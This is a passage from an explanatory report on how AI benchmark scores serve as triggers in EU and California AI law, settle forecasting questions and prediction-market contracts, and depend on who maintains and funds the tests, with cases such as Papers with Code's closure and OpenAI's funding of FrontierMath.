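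The formula would also become outdated quickly. Under the proposal, a benchmark is saturated when the three best models are within one percentage point of the maximum. Hobbhahn and colleagues thought HumanEval had plausibly saturated by May 2025 and that MMLU-Pro might soon follow. They therefore recommended revising the benchmarks, the threshold and the test instructions every six months. The Commission would have to work much faster than it has on the compute threshold, a single number that has not changed in the two years since the Act entered into force.

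### Compute and capability scores as triggers

| | Training compute | Benchmark scores |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Arithmetic spent on training | Performance on selected tasks, with a particular harness and budget |
| When the developer knows | Roughly, before training starts | After training |
| How others can check it | Inspect the developer's records, or estimate | Rerun the test, if they have the model, the tasks and the same setup |
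| How it goes stale | Ordinary models pass the threshold, and better methods produce strong models below it | Saturation, contamination, or changes to the test |

SB 53 lists criteria that are useful for this choice. Officials who recommend changes to the law's definitions must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will cover it, how simple the definition is, and whether outsiders can verify it (AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025, a database entry with the full text). Compute does well on the first two criteria. Outsiders can't determine training compute from a finished model, so they need access to records to verify it.

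The main weakness of compute is that it measures an input. Hobbhahn and colleagues point out that capability also depends heavily on the quality of the training data, which a count of operations leaves out. The count also omits the computing used when people run a model. In AISI's hacking tests, a larger token budget let the best models complete far longer tasks without further training.

A compute threshold can also become too broad. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's safety code assumed when writing it that it would apply to about 5 to 15 developers. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they warned that hundreds of models could exceed 10^25 FLOP within a few years. They urged the Commission to update the threshold, explore capability-based criteria, and give developers a quick and reliable way to contest the presumption.

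Compute is the better trigger for deciding who must run tests, because developers can plan for it and a low test score doesn't exempt them. But it is a poor guide to which safeguards a model needs, and both laws rely on developers' own evaluations for that.

### Risk tiers in the EU's Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Measure 4.1 of its safety chapter requires each signatory to define "systemic risk tiers" for four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The tiers must be measurable and defined in terms of model capabilities, though developers may also include other criteria, such as risk estimates. At least one tier must be one that the model has not yet reached.

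If a model has reached the highest tier in a developer's framework, no further level can trigger stronger safeguards. The developer must then add a higher tier and needs a test that can show whether the model has reached it, which a saturated benchmark can't do.

Several provisions of the code guard against misleadingly low scores, which could lead a developer to wrongly rule out that a model has reached a tier. Developers must match the methods that a relevant attacker could use to get the most out of the model. Their test teams need enough engineering support to find and fix software bugs and refusals that lower the results. When developers decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must add a safety margin that accounts for tests that understate ability and for the past accuracy of similar assessments.

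But the code does not name the benchmarks or scores that separate the tiers. Each developer proposes its own and justifies them to the AI Office. A "measurable" tier could be defined by a score on a fixed test, or by a written description of a capability, which experts assess using several kinds of evidence. The code also requires each developer to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. These estimates are ambiguous too, because two companies may mean different things by reaching a tier.

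The code also covers tests that lose their validity over time. Under Measure 7.6, a developer must update its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to think that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. Such grounds include developments that undermine the validity of its evaluations or substantially improve evaluation methods. If a benchmark's answers were found to have leaked into training data, a developer could therefore have to reassess a released model, even if the model had not changed.

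### Treating a new model as no riskier than an old one

The code gives benchmarks their most direct legal effect in an exemption. A developer may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier "safe reference model", separately for each kind of risk. The earlier model must have been through a full risk assessment, unless it was on the market before the code's safety chapter came out. The developer must also know enough about the earlier model and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

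The new model has to meet three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the model to cause the harm.
- Its scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks, covering both general abilities and the dangerous capability, are all equal to or below the earlier model's, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially raise the risk.
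- The developer knows of no other difference that could materially raise the risk.

If a model meets these conditions for a given risk, the developer does not need to have independent outsiders evaluate it for that risk. If the model meets them for every risk the developer has identified, the developer can also skip the regular six-monthly update of its report to the AI Office.

Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 had a similar form. This kind of reasoning saves a lot of work when a company releases many close variants, but it is also easier to make with an insensitive test. If both models score near the maximum, the benchmark will show no increase however much the new model has improved. The code requires benchmarks that are "at least state-of-the-art", which should exclude the worst cases, but the best available test can still be nearly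 saturated.

A small test can hide an improvement too. Suppose the benchmark has 200 questions and both models get about 70% right. If chance affects the two results independently, the standard error of the difference between them is

√(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 200) ≈ 4.6 percentage points

A new model that is really four points better would then score no higher than the old one about one time in five. Comparing the models' answers question by question or using a longer test usually reduces this noise. The code calls for developers to leave a safety margin wide enough for measurement errors, but does not specify how wide. An auditor should therefore ask how large an increase would have to be for the benchmark to detect it.

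An error in the original assessment can spread to every model that relied on it. To limit this, the code sets a six-month deadline if the earlier model loses its status as a safe reference. By then, the developer must either find another model that supports the comparison or complete all the work it skipped.

### California makes a company's own threshold binding

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure, and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. Its heaviest duties apply to developers whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, is above $500 million. These companies must write, publish and comply with a framework that describes, among other things, how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. A California Assembly analysis called this approach "very light-touch" because it relies on transparency.

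The law requires a large developer to "comply with" its own framework, which makes the company's choices legally binding. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law sets no minimum quality for the tests, so a company that writes a weak benchmark and a generous limit into its framework has only a weak legal duty.

xAI's December 2025 framework, written for this law, still contained the MASK limit when xAI released Grok 4.20 with a score only on a modified version of the test. Under a purely voluntary policy, outsiders could only have criticised this. Under SB 53, whether a modified test satisfies the framework became a question that the Attorney General could take to court.

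The law may therefore discourage hard dependence, because a violation is much easier to prove when a company has promised a particular score on a particular test than when it has promised an overall judgement. xAI's later framework moved towards overall judgement, though not necessarily because of the law. A separate rule offers some protection against vague promises by barring developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It might apply to a company that cites a benchmark it knows to be broken as proof of safety, but it exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

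Large developers must review their frameworks at least once a year. If one makes a material modification, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Removing a numerical limit would likely count as material, but the law's definitions do not settle whether a change to the benchmark itself counts as a modification. If a maintainer or the company regrades the benchmark's answers and keeps its name, the practical meaning of the limit can change without any change to the framework's text.

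The EU code requires more detail from developers, but mostly in private. Under Measure 1.3, reproduced on Zacherl's unofficial *Code of Practice* site (2025), each new version of a framework needs a date, a version number and a changelog that explains what changed and why. Developers must also assess their frameworks at least every 12 months and record any failures to follow them, with reasons. The AI Office receives each framework in full within five business days, but the public may get only a summary, so outside readers may not know how a company defines its risk tiers.

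From 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers. The law does not require the department to do a similar review of the tests and thresholds in companies' frameworks.

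## How forecasts and prediction markets depend on leaderboards

Companies and regulators can weigh a doubtful benchmark score against other evidence before they act. Forecasting questions usually leave less room for that, because someone settles them by looking up a published result. If the result is missing or comes from a changed test, forecasters can score poorly and traders can lose money despite making sound predictions.

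### How Metaculus settles a question

Metaculus is an online platform where people forecast events and receive scores for accuracy. It combines their forecasts into a "community prediction", a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts.

Each question has resolution criteria, which define what has to happen for each answer to be correct. Metaculus compares them to a legal contract. Many questions also have a resolution source, the page or organization whose published result settles the question. Forecasting stops on the closing date. The answer is due on the resolution date, though Metaculus often treats that date as approximate.

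Only Metaculus's administrators can settle a question on the platform. A yes-or-no question can end as "yes", "no", "ambiguous" or "annulled". Administrators choose "ambiguous" when nobody can establish what happened, for instance when reports conflict or an expected data source has disappeared. They annul a question when the facts are clear but its text doesn't fit them, as when a source changes a method the author assumed would stay the same. Metaculus does not score forecasts in either case, even accurate ones.

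A question can continue after it loses its source. If administrators judge a source defunct, obsolete or inadequate, they try to replace it with a "functional equivalent", unless the question's text rules this out. This works well for a quantity that several bodies measure, such as deaths from a disease. Benchmarks are harder to replace because two coding tests may rank models in the same order even though a score of 75% is much harder to reach on one than on the other.

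For a few questions it considers especially important, Metaculus appoints a Resolution Council, a named person or group authorized to choose the answer that best fits the criteria. This makes an ambiguous resolution less likely, but forecasters have to predict the council's judgement as well as the event.

### A medal that nobody can win

The Loebner Prize was an annual Turing test, in which judges held text conversations with programs and people and tried to tell them apart. The mathematician Alan Turing proposed the idea in 1950. The most humanlike program won a bronze medal each year. The organisers never awarded the silver medal, which they reserved for a program that fooled enough of the judges.

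A chatbot called Mitsuku won the last contest in September 2019 (Swansea University, *Mitsuku wins 2019 Loebner Prize and Best Overall Chatbot at AISB X*, 2019). The organisers had dropped the traditional format that year, and members of the public instead chatted with programs they knew were programs.

Two years later, Metaculus opened *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021). Only five people made forecasts, and their median date was July 2031. Metaculus resolved the question as ambiguous in March 2025. It could not have used a functional equivalent to resolve the question, because only the contest itself could award its medal. The author could have avoided the problem by checking in 2021 whether the contest was still running.

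### The "weakly general AI" question

A far more popular question depends on the same contest. In January 2020, the Metaculus user Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked when a single system would be able to do all of the following:

- reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner silver medal;
- score highly on a Winograd schema test, which asks what a pronoun in a deliberately tricky sentence refers to;
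- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
- learn the 1984 Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

In October 2026, the community prediction from about 1,800 forecasters on Metaculus was 3 September 2027. The middle half of the forecast ran from 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029. Forecasters had therefore put about a quarter of the probability on dates that had already passed. Some of those forecasts may be old, but others may reflect a belief that an existing system qualifies.

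The press has often used this date as a measure of AI progress. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the forecast had moved from 2050 in early 2020 to October 2042 and then to January 2026. The date later moved back again. In December 2024 Metaculus showed 11 December 2026, and ten months later it showed 17 October 2027. Forecasters may have learned how demanding the criteria were, or begun to doubt that anyone would run the tests. They are unlikely to have thought AI was getting worse, since models improved greatly over this period.

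The criterion refers to a type of Turing test, so the question can still be resolved after the contest has ended. But the type is not well defined. According to the essay *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, the 2018 final had four judges, who each questioned one program and one person at a time in four 25-minute rounds. A program had to fool half the judges to win silver. IOL's *UK university holds AI test* also says at least half, but in Canterbury Christ Church University's *Who's there?*, a judge from another year says three out of four.

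This difference matters even for a perfect imitator, which each judge would mistake for the person half the time. With four independent judges, the program has a 69% chance (11/16) of fooling at least two, but a 31% chance (5/16) of fooling at least three.

People also disagree about whether existing evidence is enough. In one experiment, judges held five-minute conversations with a person and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. One commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Large language models pass the Turing test* accepted that this met Turing's own standard of five minutes of questioning, but still thought the stricter test in the Metaculus question was useful. Traders on Manifold's *AGI When?*, a market on a high-quality adversarial Turing test, objected that five minutes was too short. *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) describes a similar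 split among writers on the subject.

Metaculus' administrators have said they interpret the silver standard as an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges. Such judges can target known weaknesses, for example by asking for the exact population of Norway, which few people know, or for instructions to make a chemical weapon, which most commercial models refuse to give. A very capable model could fail such a test unless someone trained it specifically to pass as a person, which AI companies have little commercial reason to do.

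Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026) reports a claim, shared in March by the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, that the Atari game was the only criterion left to meet. But the claim combines results from different models: GPT-4.5 for the Turing test, GPT-3 for the Winograd test and GPT-4 for the SAT. The question requires one system to meet every criterion. It also requires that the system trained on fewer than ten SAT exams, which is hard for outsiders to confirm because companies rarely disclose their training data.

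Under the question's terms (Metaculus, 2023), a direct demonstration or a confident, credible statement by the system's developers can settle such a dispute. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts whom the author chooses decide by majority vote. A date that more than a thousand people helped to predict could therefore depend on how three people interpret a test that nobody runs any more.

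Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) gives some idea of how much the choice of test affects forecasts. In October 2025, its forecast was May 2029, about 19 months later than the forecast for weakly general AI, even though the weakly general AI question required three further abilities. The gap suggests that many forecasters expected an easier test to settle the weakly general AI question. However, only 175 people had answered the adversarial Turing test question, so the two groups of forecasters may differ in other ways.

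### Forecasts for 2025 and where the results came from

Forecasts of published benchmark scores should be easier to settle than forecasts about a Turing test. AI Digest, a website that explains developments in AI, asked people to predict the best scores on five benchmarks by the end of 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that 421 people took part between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Epoch AI later compared the forecasts with the results. Most participants had some experience in AI, but few had more than five years of it. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

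| Benchmark | Starting score in the survey | Median forecast | Result | Origin of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven tasks |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | Evaluator not named in Epoch AI's analysis |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% | Evaluator not named in Epoch AI's analysis |
| OSWorld (using a desktop computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | Evaluator not named in Epoch AI's analysis; corrected from 66.3% |
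| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | Epoch AI's own tests |

Epoch AI refers readers to the original survey for the reasoning behind the three results without a named evaluator. The correction to OSWorld, made after Epoch AI published its analysis, doubled the forecasters' error from 6.3 to 12.6 points. OSWorld's maintainers also changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the forecasters and the final evaluator were partly working from different tests.

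The RE-Bench result required an estimate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, built the benchmark from seven open-ended problems. A score of 1 matches a human expert's reference solution. The survey asked for the best score on all seven problems, but the final figure of 1.13 covers only five. Epoch AI also says that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have beaten Gemini 3 Pro if someone had tested them. The forecast of 1.1 was therefore close to the final figure, but the true best score may have been higher.

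On SWE-bench Verified, the organisers counted only scores from a single attempt at each task, so they rejected the 71.7% that OpenAI had announced for o3, which came from the best of five attempts. Epoch AI's analysis still lists 71.7% as the starting point after o3's announcement, although the best score under the organisers' rule in December 2024 was 62%. Forecasters who started from o3's figure thought they were predicting a rise of about 16 points to reach 88%, but a valid score had to rise by 26.

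Cybench had the opposite problem. The survey gave the starting score as 35% because the organisers did not know that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. The median forecaster expected a rise of 27 points, to 62%. The same rise from 45% would have given a forecast of 72% and halved the error. The organisers did protect this question against changes to the test by tying it to the 40 tasks in the original Cybench paper.

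Many people started their FrontierMath forecasts from o3's score of about 25%, which came from OpenAI's internal tests. The final result of 40.7% came from Epoch AI, whose own highest score for o3 was 18.7%. That result may be sound, but it isn't quite comparable with the 25% score.

Despite these problems, the forecasters' uncertainty about the benchmarks was reasonable. Participants could give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. These ranges contained the result 87% of the time for SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench, 86% for OSWorld, 77% for FrontierMath and 70% for Cybench. They contained it only 58% of the time for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, where the median forecast was $16 billion and the result was $30.4 billion. People who predict benchmark scores fairly well may still be poor at predicting AI's effects on the economy.

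### Grading the *AI 2027* scenario

A long scenario has no single resolution source, so its authors or readers have to find evidence for each part. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes how AI might advance to superintelligence during 2027. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that quantitative progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. It found most of the qualitative predictions for 2025 on pace.

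The scenario's clearest miss was its forecast that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best score rose only to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted increase. This was easy to check because the scores are published, though faults in some of the benchmark's tasks could limit them.

Other predictions were harder to grade. The group compared its forecasts with METR's time horizon, the length of coding task that a model can complete with a given reliability. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a central trajectory from the group's model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the graph that the group had originally published, because the graph contained an error. The grade therefore depended on which version of the forecast was used.

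Companies no longer disclose much about training compute, so there was no reliable source for that prediction. The group's best guess was that no leading company had done a training run substantially larger than GPT-4.5's, but it described its uncertainty as extremely wide. The group had also lowered its starting estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research, which left its estimate for the end of 2025 close to the original starting figure. There was little evidence on this speed-up. METR's trial with open-source developers found that AI tools slowed them down, while Anthropic's technical staff reported a median doubling of their coding speed.

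The overall figure also depends on how the group combined its results. Averaging the categories gave between 58% and 66% of the predicted pace, while the median of the 15 individual predictions was 84%. The group preferred the lower figures because seven of the individual predictions were about compute, which it considers less central. This choice has a large effect on the implied date. The scenario reaches superintelligence about 33 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, this becomes

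33 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 51 months

or mid-2029. At 84% it would be about 39 months, or mid-2028. The group's own model, which also allows for slower growth in computing and staff, gives mid-2030.

### Polymarket's contracts on Arena

On Polymarket, traders buy and sell shares that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Several of its AI contracts depend on Arena (also called Chatbot Arena or LMArena), a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes. Accrue's *Which company has the best AI model end of January* lists $29.0 million of trading in one of these contracts, for January 2026.

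In Polymarket's contract *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?*, "best" means ranked first on Arena's text leaderboard at noon Eastern Time on 31 December. Ties in rank go to the model with the higher score, and if the scores are also identical, to the company whose name comes first alphabetically. The contract uses the ranking without style control, an adjustment for the length and formatting of answers, while Polymarket's *Which company has top AI model end of June?* uses the ranking with style control. The two types of contract can therefore have different winners on the same day.

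The contracts also differ in what happens if Arena disappears:

| Question | Temporary outage | Permanent loss |
|---|---|---|
| Which company leads Arena at the end of 2026? | Wait for Arena to return | Another resolution source decides |
| Will any model reach a given Arena score by 31 December 2026? | Wait for Arena to return | "No" |
| How will xAI's next model score when it first appears on Arena? | Wait up to seven days after release | "No" |

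The terms in the second row come from Accrue's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?*, and those in the third row come from Polymarket's *Next xAI Model*. The xAI contract gives the leaderboard's address as arena.ai, while the others give lmarena.ai.

Suppose that Arena closed permanently on 15 December 2026, with company A in first place and no model having reached 1,550 points. Everyone who bet "no" on a score of 1,550 would win, even if a much stronger model came out the next week. To settle the contract on the best company, someone would have to choose another ranking. If that ranking put company B first, shares in B would pay $1 and shares in A would pay nothing.

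The rule for a missing source also affects the price before anything goes wrong. Let p be the chance that a model reaches the score if Arena stays open, and let q be the chance that Arena closes permanently before any model does. If the two are independent, the chance of a "yes" is

P(yes) = p × (1 − q)

Accrue listed the 1,550-point contract at 26.5%. If traders thought there was a 10% chance of closure, this price would imply that p was 29.4%. Someone who quoted 26.5% as the market's forecast of AI progress would be slightly too pessimistic. For the company contract, the corresponding formula is

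P(A wins) = a × (1 − q) + b × q

where a is the chance that A leads Arena and b is the chance that it leads the replacement. Nobody can estimate b well without knowing what the replacement will be.

When traders dispute an outcome on Polymarket, holders of the cryptocurrency token UMA can vote on it. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) calculated that disputed events of all kinds had attracted $972 million in trading. Finance Magnates' *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* reports the objection that large token holders may vote on markets where they have money at stake. Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan, has called the process "messy" and indicated that improvements are coming. These voters have more to decide when a contract leaves open what will replace a leaderboard than when it resolves to "no" if the leaderboard is unavailable.

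### Three errors behind a missed forecast

A forecaster can be wrong about AI, wrong about the test, or right about both and lose because a different test settled the question. Let F be the forecast, R the result that settled it, and M the result that the test the forecaster had in mind would have given. Then

R − F = (M − F) + (R − M)

A forecast's error has two parts. The first comes from the forecaster's mistakes about AI and about the test they had in mind, and the second comes from settling the question with a different test. The two parts can cancel. The median forecast for FrontierMath was only 0.7 points too low. But if OpenAI's method would have given a score six points higher than the Epoch AI score that settled the question, as it did for o3, a forecaster who had OpenAI's method in mind was 6.7 points too low.

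Participants' explanations can help separate errors about AI from errors about the test. On RE-Bench, some people predicted scores above the estimated maximum of 1.82, so they evidently misunderstood the scale. On SWE-bench Verified, the median forecast of 88% required a single model to solve more tasks than the 87% solved by all the models Epoch AI had ever tested, combined. On Cybench, some forecasters expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores, which is a belief about disclosure and is weak evidence of how capable they thought the models would be.

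A wide range of forecasts can be hard to interpret. Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* received forecasts from 791 people, and the middle half of their answers ranged from 40% to 75%. A forecaster who answered 40% and one who answered 75% might have agreed entirely about what AI could do but disagreed about how strict the judges would be.

Forecasters in the AI Digest survey also estimated the chance that OpenAI would report a "high" rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks under its own framework by the end of 2025. Their median forecast was 30%. In April 2025, OpenAI replaced that framework with one that tracked biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, but not radiological or nuclear risks. Binksmith and colleagues wrote the next month that the question would resolve as ambiguous, which would have left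 the forecasts unscored, but Epoch AI's later analysis lists the answer as "yes". With that answer, a 30% forecast gets 0.49 under the usual squared-error score, where 0 is perfect and a constant forecast of 50% gets 0.25. Epoch AI concluded that forecasters had underestimated the risk, which is fair only if a "high" rating means the same under the new framework as it did under the old one.

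## Checking who runs a benchmark, who pays and who could close it

Anyone basing a commitment, law or contract on a benchmark should first check who runs it, as whoever wrote the Loebner medal question could have done. Most of this information is in the maintainer's description of itself, the acknowledgements in the paper that introduced the benchmark, and news of investments.

- What is the maintainer's legal form, and who could order it to stop?
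- How many people can run and repair the test?
- Who funds the work, and until when?
- Does the maintainer sell anything to the developers whose models it scores?
- Who has seen the test items and the answers?
- Who can change, remove or withhold a score, and must they announce it?
- Has the maintainer named a successor, or a place where the results will stay?

A benchmark can still be useful if one of these answers is bad, but the answer suggests which failure to plan for. For example, a volunteer project may be honest but shut down next year. A rich company may keep a test running for a decade but have commercial reasons to please some of the developers it ranks.

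### The closure of Papers with Code

Papers with Code, a free website launched in 2018, linked machine learning papers to their code and ranked models by published results. Facebook, now Meta, bought it in December 2019. *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca, 2026) recounts that the site joined Facebook with assurances that it would remain a "neutral, open and free resource". Researchers could submit results for other people's models as well as their own, and many came to treat the site's tables as the record of the best score on each benchmark.

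Meta closed Papers with Code on 24 July 2025. Users had no warning. According to Coursera, the announcement of a partnership between Meta and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, came the next day. CSPaper, a forum for researchers, reported that people noticed the closure on 26 July, when the address began redirecting to the code-hosting site GitHub and the search function and leaderboards were gone. Arnaud, a researcher who had uploaded datasets from a 2019 competition on biology texts, could find neither the datasets nor any announcement about what would happen to them (*Missing dataset after PapersWithCode migration*).

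Much of the data survived. GitHub still has the last public snapshot of the papers, methods, datasets and results, and a Hugging Face user, christopher, keeps a public copy with files from the end of July. But *Papers with Code* (2026), a page by Codesota, a would-be successor to the old site, counts 9,327 leaderboards and 5,628 datasets that the old site no longer serves. Programs that looked up the best score also stopped working, and Codesota's *Papers with Code · API* (2026) lists the requests they can no longer make. López-Moreno and colleagues think some of the information, including links that third parties had contributed, cannot be fully recovered.

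Someone who wants to check what the best score was in June 2025 can probably still find it in the July snapshot of Papers with Code. But nobody can use that snapshot to settle a contract that depended on the best score the site would list on 31 December 2025.

The replacements for Papers with Code measure different things. As López-Moreno and colleagues explain, Papers with Code accepted results from any platform, but Hugging Face requires a model to be publicly available on its own site and to work with its evaluation software. This rule excludes the closed models that hold many of the top scores. In May 2026, Niels, a Hugging Face engineer, described a new site under the old name in *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features*. A week after its launch, the new site had about 3,000 results. A clause that refers only to "Papers with Code" could now mean either the site that shut down or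 the new one.

Asking several of the seven questions would have exposed the risk years earlier. The site belonged to one company, which had no obvious income from it, and nobody outside that company could enforce the 2019 promise. The site had no named successor until after it closed.

### Retiring the Open LLM Leaderboard

Hugging Face created the Open LLM Leaderboard in 2023 after its researchers found it nearly impossible to reproduce published scores. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explains that the leaderboard addressed this by running every model on the same questions, in the same order and with the same setup. *Challenging Human-Level Models*, a news report on the 2024 overhaul, puts the leaderboard's audience at two million unique visitors in a year.

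That service used Hugging Face's computing power for every model that anyone submitted. In *Are no models being evaluated due to the lighteval/MATH-Hard dataset being unavailable?*, a user, T145, asked about a backlog, and the leaderboard's team replied that its computing cluster was full. T145 had also tried to run the tests independently, but one of the datasets was no longer available to outsiders, although the team still had access. Outsiders were therefore already losing the ability to reproduce the scores before the leaderboard closed.

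In March 2025, burtenshaw, who works at Hugging Face, announced that the leaderboard was "completed, retired, dead" and recommended several others, including Arena. burtenshaw argued that sharing the work among many leaderboards was more sustainable than relying on one company. A user replied that the recommended leaderboards mostly covered the big providers' models, and that independent developers had therefore lost the place where they could compare their own.

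Both are partly right. Several leaderboards are less likely to all disappear at once than a single one is to disappear, but none of those in the post offered the same service, which was to run a fixed set of general tests on any open model for free.

Hugging Face's *OpenEvals* lists the leaderboard, which evaluated more than 11,000 models, among its archived projects, and the results can still be downloaded. The company's *Open LLM Leaderboard Archive* holds 7,059 datasets from the first version, which was replaced with harder tests in June 2024. A commitment that cites an old score can therefore still point to the evidence, but one that requires a score for a future model needs someone else to run the tests.

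Giving decent notice of a closure takes little effort. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit, announced on its *Leaderboards* page that the site would stop accepting submissions at the end of April 2025 but that it planned to keep showing past results. Ai2 later moved the date to mid-May. Users had time to save what they needed and choose another test.

### A benchmark that borrows its grader

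Even a well-maintained benchmark can lose a component that someone else owns. Since 2017, Google's subsidiary Jigsaw has offered Perspective API, a free service that scores text for "toxicity". Several benchmarks use it to score how toxic models' responses are. Jigsaw is closing the service at the end of 2026.

Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, found 241 papers that use or study the service, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models. They also report that Jigsaw, which controlled the grader, had already changed benchmark results by retraining its model without fixed versions or a full list of changes. When other researchers rescored the RealToxicityPrompts dataset with a later version, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which cut the number labelled toxic by 49%. The rescoring also changed the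 ranking of 37 models on the toxicity test in HELM, a widely used collection of benchmarks.

The prompts in those benchmarks will stay public after the closure, but nobody will be able to grade a new model's responses with Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. Researchers can use these to test whether a substitute grader agrees with the original, but not to look up scores for text that a model has not written yet.

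Anyone vetting a benchmark should therefore ask the grader's owner the seven questions too. Many newer tests use a commercial language model as the grader, and its developer can withdraw or alter it, as Jigsaw did. If the developer also has models on the benchmark, it is grading its competitors' models.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

FrontierMath, one of the benchmarks in the 2025 forecasts, raises questions about funding and access. Epoch AI, a nonprofit, announced the benchmark in November 2024 without mentioning that OpenAI had paid for it. Epoch disclosed the funding on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced o3's score of about 25%. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known who was paying.

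OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It also had access to the problems and solutions, except for a held-out set, which the maintainer keeps from developers so that they can't train on it. In January 2025 Epoch AI admitted that it should have been more open. It said that its contract had barred it from disclosing the arrangement until around the launch of o3, and that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems.

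Even if OpenAI kept to that agreement, access could still help it, because a developer can benefit from having the problems without training on them. It can find out which areas of mathematics its model is weak in and collect other training data for them. It can also compare several versions of a model on the test and announce the best.

A held-out set lets the maintainer look for such an advantage. If the two groups of problems are equally hard, the difference

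D = (share solved among problems the developer has seen) − (share solved among held-out problems)

should be near zero for an honest score and positive for an inflated one. Epoch AI later added a harder tier to FrontierMath, again with OpenAI's funding, and kept back 20 of its 48 private problems. When Epoch AI tested GPT-5.2 Pro on this tier, the model solved 5 of the 28 problems that OpenAI had access to and 10 of the 20 that it did not. D was therefore about −32 percentage points, the opposite of what leaked answers would produce.

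This is good evidence for that model on that tier. It doesn't rule out that OpenAI exploited its access with earlier models, and with so few problems, the held-out ones may have been easier by chance. But it is much better than a verbal assurance, because an outsider can see how the result would have differed if OpenAI had exploited its access.

The case also shows why the date of disclosure matters. Readers who saw o3's score on launch day could learn about the funding, but those who had read about FrontierMath as an independent benchmark six weeks earlier had no reason to ask who paid for it. Without OpenAI's money, though, the test might not have existed. A user could reasonably accept FrontierMath for comparing OpenAI's own models over time, and ask for results on the held-out problems before using it to compare them with a competitor's.

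### Meta's stake in Scale AI

Scale AI sells training data to AI developers and publishes tests of their models. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for a 49% stake in the company, and Scale AI's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's AI work. Meta's competitors use Scale AI's benchmarks to advertise their own models.

In the references of its card for Grok 4.5, xAI credits Scale AI with two of the tests it reports. SWE-Bench Pro tests coding, and xAI used FORTRESS to check whether the model refuses requests about radiological and nuclear weapons. Scale AI also made Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, with the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit.

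Meta's stake in Scale AI could give it access to private test items, advance knowledge of what the next test will cover, or influence over which models are listed. The stake gives Meta no advantage on questions that anyone can download. There is no public evidence that Meta has used Scale AI to gain such access, knowledge or influence, and the stake reportedly carries no voting rights. Still, a regulator that wants to rely on one of Scale AI's private test sets should ask for written rules on who at Meta can see it.

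Ownership is the most visible link between test makers and developers, but some test makers also sell to developers. Of the ten coding benchmarks in the Grok 4.5 card, xAI credits six to companies: Datacurve, Mercor, Scale AI, Abundant AI, Proximal and Artificial Analysis. Several of these companies also sell data or training environments to AI developers. Such a firm has a reason to publish tests on which current models do badly, since low scores help it persuade developers that they need its data. It might also sell material that closely resembles its own test.

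These makers have considerable power over the ranking. Datacurve's DeepSWE appears in the card in two versions. On version 1.0, which Artificial Analysis ran with each developer's own harness, Grok 4.5 scored 62.0% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 55.8%. On version 1.1, which Datacurve ran with a common harness, Opus 4.8 scored 59% and Grok 4.5 scored 53%. There may be good technical reasons for both choices, but a buyer who saw only one version would pick whichever model led on it.

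### Arena and *The Leaderboard Illusion*

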